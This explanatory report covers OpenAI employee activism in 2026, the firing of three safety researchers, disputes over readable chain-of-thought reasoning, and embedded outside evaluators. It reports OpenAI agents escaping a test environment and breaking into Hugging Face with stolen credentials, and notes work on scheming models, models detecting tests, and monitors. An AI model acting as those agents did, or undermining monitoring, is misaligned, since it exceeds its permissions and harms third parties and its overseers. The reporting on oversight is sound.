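Staff also worried that people would mistake Leading the Future's views for OpenAI's. OpenAI said the gift was personal. But Brockman had told WIRED in February that his political donations served the company's mission, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. When an OpenAI employee wrote online that the company's policy team disagreed with Leading the Future on some issues, Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, replied that "LTF is seen as the real voice of OpenAI" there. He said congressional offices routinely described the group's wishes as OpenAI's because OpenAI's executives funded it.

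The group's methods made the association more embarrassing. Its sister organisation, a nonprofit called Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. In May a marketing agency working for the nonprofit offered people $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. One of them was Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about the offer.

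### From a tense meeting to the Slack messages

In February, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not donate to political groups any time soon, though employees could still support whomever they liked. He told CNN that this was because OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). That week, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for more AI regulation.

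Employees kept complaining after the memo. In May they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, at a meeting that one employee described to Transformer as tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Lehane was not neutral, since he had advised on setting up the group. OpenAI says he was consulted at the start and is no longer involved.

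Staff also objected to OpenAI's own support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after employees expressed their disappointment, the company withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill.

On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post about the super PAC, according to Lovely, who obtained messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. The published version, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), says that the company has not donated to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future and has no "visibility into their operations". It also criticises "astroturfing", disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

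Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, thought the statement would be useful to show to congressional staff.

But the leaked messages also show a good deal of anger. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of Lovely's report, describes engineers and researchers warning managers that the political involvement was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic. The summary says managers acknowledged the damage, but it doesn't name the employees who warned them.

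Brockman replied to staff on Slack about ten days after the post. He wrote that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. He said the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", which did not rule out later donations. He did not announce the decision outside the company, and it became public when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

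Critics outside OpenAI had meanwhile attacked the June post. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the company of lying about its part in creating the super PAC. Transformer published text messages from May in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, wrote that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had paid anything. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, though OpenAI said the Brockmans hadn't donated to Build American AI either. His messages are evidence of how an insider saw the relationship, but they don't prove that the company gave money.

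Days after OpenAI criticized astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor had run anonymous accounts on X. One account posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages.

### Staff fund the other side

In June, technology workers and unions launched a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given the PAC more than $215,000.

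Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of this, about nine-tenths of the total, so the total is a poor measure of how many people at OpenAI agreed. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each, and the group said at least three more employees would appear in later filings. Other records suggest that the opposition was wider. People who named OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, and Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI workers' political giving had aligned with Anthropic's.

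A political donation is an unusual form of dissent because federal filings publicly list the donor's name and employer, and because it costs money even if nobody retaliates. OpenAI had explained Brockman's gift by telling everyone that employees could take part in politics in a personal capacity, so it could hardly punish researchers for relying on the same rule. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took the researchers' donations as a sign that staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

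Guardrails Alliance, which has an interest in claiming a victory, later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of course. The staff donations can't have added much to that pressure, because they became public a month after his message.

### What changed Brockman's mind

The missed payment makes it less certain that employees "forced" Brockman to back down, as Lovely's headline says. His second gift was due by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane in May and the Slack exchange in June. He may already have had doubts, perhaps because of earlier criticism, or he may just have been late. The group's other main backers, Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, put in another $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

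Brockman explained himself to staff and to nobody else, which is the best evidence that they mattered. He had good reason to care about their opinion, because some of OpenAI's scarce top researchers could continue their work at Anthropic. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Similarly, Lovely believes that OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' July cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face because hiding it would have turned employees against the company.

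The title of another essay by Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, implies that this leverage may not last. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's gift, showed that scarce skills don't protect everyone.

Public hostility probably contributed too. An online campaign called QuitGPT had urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's support for Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. In a Pew survey, 58% of American adults worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. The effect of public hostility is hard to separate from that of staff pressure, because the damage to OpenAI's reputation was one of the staff's main arguments.

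OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is a more speculative explanation for its president's decision to stop giving. A company preparing to attract investors has reason to avoid a political scandal, and Bruce Freed, whose nonprofit monitors corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' contributions can pose a serious risk to a company. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) mentions both the share offering and the donation but doesn't connect the offering with his decision.

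There is little sign that staff persuaded Brockman that Leading the Future was wrong about regulation. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of its spending, but the reason he gave staff in June for withdrawing was the distraction. If they had convinced him, he could have criticised the group publicly. His withdrawal cost the group money it had expected, but it kept his first $25 million, and by late October it was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races.

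### OpenAI's explanation and a complaint from Washington

OpenAI treats the gift as Brockman's private business, so it has explained only its own policies. It backed the Illinois bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that AI's capabilities had entered a new stage. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company in this direction. A spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside OpenAI but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its positions.

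These explanations are hard to test against each other. The researchers who argue for regulation are often the ones who measure what the technology can do, so a manager who acts on their measurements may also be giving in to their demands. Curi's sources also say that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it, which would have led OpenAI to change in the same way even if its staff had kept quiet.

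According to Curi, policymakers are frustrated that AI companies oppose rules at one point and support them at another. One source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was no longer "acting as a leader in driving policy". A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the voluntary safety accord that Brockman had just signed for it.

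The complaint has some merit, because officials can't rely on an executive's promise if employees may overturn it. But in its best-known changes of position, OpenAI always moved towards accepting more regulation. Trump had signed an order to stop states from making their own AI laws, so his allies may have objected to that move towards regulation as much as to how often the company changed its position.

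### When staff brought Altman back

OpenAI's employees had used their bargaining power far more forcefully in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman with barely any explanation. Brockman resigned as chairman in protest, and nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

Altman had encouraged the idea of a letter to the board. On 19 November he asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whether the team should send one, according to messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. She answered that it wouldn't matter because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Later he suggested "a petition of everyone saying they will quit". His first question suggests that staff were already considering a letter, so these texts don't prove that it was his idea.

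Murati was wrong about the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, so staff could threaten to quit at little risk and were easy to believe. The head of the software company Salesforce offered to match their pay. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concludes that the prospect of a mass departure ended the revolt against Altman, who returned after five days. Three directors lost their seats, and the two newcomers were reputed to be friendlier to investors.

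The signers had several possible motives. The board had given them little reason to accept its decision. Many also owned equity that a collapse could make worthless. Some may have thought that scattering OpenAI's researchers among competitors would make AI development less safe. And once most colleagues had signed, refusing would have been riskier for anyone who hoped to keep working under Altman. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how strong the threat was than of what each person believed.

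OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, but staff stopped it from removing its chief executive by threatening to quit. In 2026 a smaller group of researchers used the fear of losing talent to argue for stricter rules. Executives have to take such a threat seriously when the employees making it are hard to replace, whether those employees want the company to be more careful or less.

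## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that the public learned Brockman had stopped funding Leading the Future. It told them in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., and the news came out on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say they followed the company's rules at the time, and believe they were fired for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outsiders. Outsiders can't fully check either account because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and some of the messages no longer exist.

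### Their work, and why models' reasoning matters

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. In 2023, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led the programme for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the word "pacing" and signed the July petition that adopted the term, "Pacing the Frontier". In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring what models write while they reason. Their co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

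Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. People can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study of models that secretly pursue their own aims, said its results relied on being able to read and trust this reasoning. A model that reasoned longer while writing down fewer steps might be more capable, but overseers would have less to read. The design, or "architecture", of such a model is also a valuable trade secret, because rivals who learned it could copy it without paying for the research.

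These two concerns conflict as soon as companies try to cooperate. Companies can't promise each other to avoid a kind of architecture without saying which kind they mean, so anyone who negotiates the promise, a job Balesni took on, has to talk to outsiders about the subject the companies are most secretive about.

### The proposal and Ryan Greenblatt

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build less readable models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid building such models. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished, Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

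By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says he showed it to colleagues and raised it with a senior executive and a board member. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy that left out the company's secrets. If this is right, he had already raised the matter at almost every level of the company, and he contacted Greenblatt as part of a project that some of his superiors knew about.

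### The Hugging Face inquiry

Greenblatt was soon working inside OpenAI too. In July, hundreds of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers investigated using the agents' written reasoning, and the company agreed to let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, also examine the incident.

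People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from METR, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs.

beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the start of the resulting report, says that Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had first offered them two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered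 much worse than a human researcher's. Their report in late August nevertheless revealed the scale of the attack. It also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions.

Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. That summer, Greenblatt was involved with the company both as an investigator of the attack and as a participant in the debate about architectures. An employee could easily have had permission to discuss one subject with him but not the other.

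### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". But he also said publicly that he worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian version of an AFP report, adds that he acknowledged Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

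Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak. The security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the chats with him. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never shares confidential information with reporters.

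OpenAI fired the three about a week after inspecting their phones. In Korbak's account, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the head of safety told him at his last meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story and say they don't know who did. They point out that the leak undermined their own work on an agreement between companies. That makes sense, because a rival may see little point in holding back if it believes OpenAI has already gone ahead. But someone alarmed by the technique might have hoped that publicity would stop it, so the argument can't clear anyone. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of talking to The Information.

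### The letter of 8 October and the reply

The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups on Thursday 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They also wanted it to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules about such contacts.

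The company had already told staff in the previous day's memo that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. On 9 October it published a reply saying that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. It stood by the dismissals and said they had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

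Outsiders can't learn much from OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations because, as thezvi points out, the company would have expressed strong support for all three whether or not it meant it. Its later dealings with evaluators are better evidence of whether it did.

### The charges against each researcher

**Tomek Korbak.** OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says the company told him this only verbally and didn't specify which messages it meant. He also says that talking to METR was his job, and in the letter he and his colleagues argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the inquiry. That makes an honest mistake plausible, but if OpenAI's rule against unauthorised channels was already in force, Korbak could have broken it by using Signal, even if he disclosed nothing he shouldn't have. Korbak believes the real reason was his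 months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. But people can disagree in good faith about which details are sensitive. A document that doesn't describe how a type of architecture works might still help a competitor by revealing that the company is worried about it. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

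OpenAI told Jasmine Wang that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her access to the inbox to help with recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says her mail program mixed the executive's messages with hers, and that in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and shared nothing.

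OpenAI's statements about this charge are hard to reconcile. It first said that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. OpenAI also says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and Wang describes such a mistake. It must therefore disbelieve some of her account or object to something she hasn't mentioned. In their letter, the researchers mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo" but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

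OpenAI also told NPR in a statement carried by KJZZ that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### What is agreed, and what evidence would settle the rest

Both sides accept that conversations took place on Signal and that some messages disappeared. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited the disappearing messages as one reason, and Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Wang agrees that she opened the executive's email. The two sides disagree about permission, content and motive.

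| Disputed question | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Did Korbak contact Greenblatt in a way OpenAI had forbidden? | The rules that applied during the METR inquiry, and the date when staff received them |
| Did Balesni reveal secrets in the copy he sent to Greenblatt? | The copy, the original and the terms of his authorisation |
| Did Wang open the executive's email by accident, and how often? | The access log, her requests to IT and her message to the executive |
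| Did the three commit a further breach that they left out of their letter? | The investigators' findings, with a chance for the researchers to answer them |
| Would OpenAI have fired less critical employees for the same conduct? | Records of how it treated others who used Signal with outsiders or opened mail that wasn't theirs |

The last question matters most in judging whether the stated reasons were a pretext, and only OpenAI has the records. The missing messages are a problem for everyone, because Signal's timer normally erases messages from both phones, so Greenblatt may not be able to supply them either. If the researchers are telling the truth, those messages would have been their best evidence.

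OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish a list of charges, particularly one that describes trade secrets. But the researchers say they received no written explanation either, and OpenAI could have given them one privately. An independent person bound to secrecy could also compare the documents and report only whether they support the charges.

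A lawsuit might force some of this evidence into the open, but there appears to have been no public report by late November that any of the three had sued. Whether the law protected their contacts with evaluators is a separate question. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he blames an internal culture of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, and accuses the company of obstructing his inquiries. OpenAI replied that its response had been extensive and transparent and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. The suit may bring out documents from the same summer, though it isn't about the dismissals.

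### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher over contact with outsiders. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and methods against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and he says the personnel department officially warned him for doing so. The company fired him mainly over a different document, a set of ideas he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. By his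 account, however, OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner remembers that remark correctly, it is direct evidence that a complaint to the board influenced the decision. Nobody has produced similar evidence about the 2026 dismissals. Aschenbrenner also knew which document the company objected to, whereas Korbak says he still doesn't know which messages got him fired. There may have been another source of tension in 2024. Aschenbrenner says interviewers asked him about his team's loyalty to the company, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

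The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president in charge of product policy, in January for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that it could keep them away from teenagers. Beiermeister called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

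In each of these cases, OpenAI cited a breach of conduct and denied that criticism played any part, while at least one of the people it dismissed said the accusation was false or not the real reason. Reporters are much more likely to write about the dismissal of a known critic than of someone who broke the same rule but had never criticised anything. Without knowing how many non-critics OpenAI fired for similar breaches, we can't tell whether critics ran a greater risk. The cases do show that sharing documents with outside researchers put an employee's job at risk well before 2026, even if he believed he had removed the secrets.

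### Are the remaining staff afraid?

Korbak, Balesni and Wang say the dismissals have had a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, also criticised the company publicly. Mishkin warned staff at any laboratory that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

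All of these people have left OpenAI, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in the question. They are passing on what others told them, and the colleagues they cite are anonymous, which isn't surprising because frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a newspaper. thezvi noted soon after the dismissals that people at OpenAI had not commented, but they may have kept quiet because they didn't know what had happened or thought the company was right.

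Similar complaints were made before this case. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over publication. Some of the fear in October 2026 may therefore have existed before the case began.

OpenAI says it encourages its staff to argue about safety, and that they do so every day, often in "spirited and highly critical" terms. There is good evidence that it tolerated a lot of criticism. Balesni wrote on X, while he worked there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July petition. But an employee could conclude from the dismissals that the company permits harsh opinions and punishes close contact with outsiders. That conclusion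 would do little harm to debate on Slack, but it would greatly harm evaluators, who rely on staff to tell them where to look.

OpenAI could measure part of the effect from its own records by comparing how many staff each month requested permission to speak to outside researchers, or posted objections in its safety channels, before and after 1 October. Reports to the anonymous hotline would be harder to interpret, because frightened staff might use it more instead of speaking openly, or might stop using it too. Evaluators could count how many employees approach them uninvited.

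An anonymous survey run by an outside body would come closer to measuring fear. If nobody asked the same questions before October, a survey now couldn't show a change. It could still compare staff who work with outside groups with colleagues who don't, and OpenAI with another laboratory. If fear were much higher only among OpenAI staff who deal with evaluators, the dismissals would be a likely cause.

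### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has kept working with METR, but on narrower terms than Altman's promise suggested.

OpenAI's earlier agreements with outside evaluators were also restrictive. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) says OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the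 building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI set out four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

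On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the main terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes those for Apollo's own work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limits |
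|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on rewards | OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal. The scope of a further study of monitoring is not yet settled |
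| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Redwood Research is not on the list. Greenblatt has since moved to METR.

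OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's Slack and only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Interviews with staff reveal an evaluator's blind spots, she told NPR (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

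Korbak now calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI responds that such assessments have no accepted standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Balesni's recollection makes it doubtful that the dismissals caused the retreat. He says that outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left, and that he asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate after Altman's public commitment.

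Apollo's assessment agreement with OpenAI gives it more freedom to publish than METR and Redwood had in the monitoring pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

OpenAI controls Apollo's conversations with staff more tightly. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, though it can ask the company to approve more people. This partly meets the letter's request for clear rules, since approved employees have some protection against accusations of using "unsanctioned channels". But an employee who has noticed something their managers would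 prefer to hide can't tell Apollo in confidence.

In October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, promising it office space, hardware and access to internal tools. The agreement is based on the opposite assumption, that employees should share whatever the company hasn't excluded. Korbak's ordinary conversations with an evaluator would probably have been safer under that rule, but Balesni's might not have been, because the exclusions cover model architectures.

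Anthropic also has problems with independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. An Anthropic employee might raise a concern freely with an Accenture evaluator and still wonder how willing the firm would be to criticise a business partner.

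## Public resignations, group chats and joint letters in 2026

Korbak, Balesni and Wang published their letter after OpenAI had dismissed them. Three researchers resigned in 2026 and publicly explained why. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic on 9 February. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced that she was leaving OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight.

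### What each of them disclosed

Sharma posted a two-page letter with footnotes. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he wrote about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) adds that he was worried about bioterrorism. His most pointed remark about his work concerned "pressures to set aside what matters most". Semafor applies the phrase to the whole safety team, while Tech Brew applies it to Sharma himself. Neither report mentions a particular decision or a test that Anthropic skipped.

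Hitzig had a much narrower complaint. She wrote in The New York Times that she was resigning because OpenAI was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot things they would tell few others, and she feared OpenAI would repeat Facebook's mistakes. OpenAI says it will label the advertisements and that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected these promises to weaken, because advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

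Coxon accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

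| Researcher | What other people could check | Judgement or prediction | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Little beyond his job and his departure | The world is in peril, and people at Anthropic feel pressure to set aside what matters most | None in Tech Brew's or Semafor's report |
| Hitzig | OpenAI was introducing advertisements and had made promises about them | The income will tempt OpenAI to break its promises | Tech Brew gives OpenAI's advertising policy but no reply to her |
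| Coxon | People building AI privately fear that it could kill everyone | Neither company is acting responsibly | No immediate comment from either company, though two Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him about the danger |

The policy was public, so Hitzig's readers could watch whether OpenAI kept to it and didn't have to trust her. Ad labels are easy to check, but it would be much harder for an outsider to find out whether an advertiser's money had affected an answer.

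Coxon's checkable claim was about what people believed rather than what Anthropic had done. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. The headline called him a whistleblower, but he reported no misconduct, and a regulator can't investigate a fear the way it could investigate a missing test. He also made one technical claim that other researchers could examine, which was that models now recognize when people are testing them. He called this "just a daily fact" of the work.

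Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then vanish would slow anything down. That criticism seems fair of Sharma's letter but not of Hitzig's article. The same week, two co-founders left Elon Musk's company xAI with friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out, so not every departure that week was necessarily a protest.

### How private fears became public

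Coxon had moved to Anthropic only in May, because he thought it more open about safety than OpenAI. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he grew more worried after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Before he left, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon tried voice before exit, though only for a few months.

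In response to what Coxon wrote, one Anthropic colleague posted in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken the chat public and that this was a good thing. A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times quotes both messages. Both came from people who approved of what he had done, and staff who disagreed may have said so elsewhere or kept quiet. The messages still support his claim that some of his colleagues were saying such things in private.

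Better evidence came from people who gave their names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men still worked for Anthropic, so they had more to lose than Coxon.

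Neither statement amounts to full agreement with Coxon. In the rest of his post, quoted in Mint's *They want to slow down*, Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. He therefore confirmed the fear without accepting that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

Others followed within days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who had already criticised Google's Pentagon deal, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, announced they were resigning. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told The New York Times that "a bit of a dam break" was under way, and that people had long kept quiet because they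 feared seeming too extreme.

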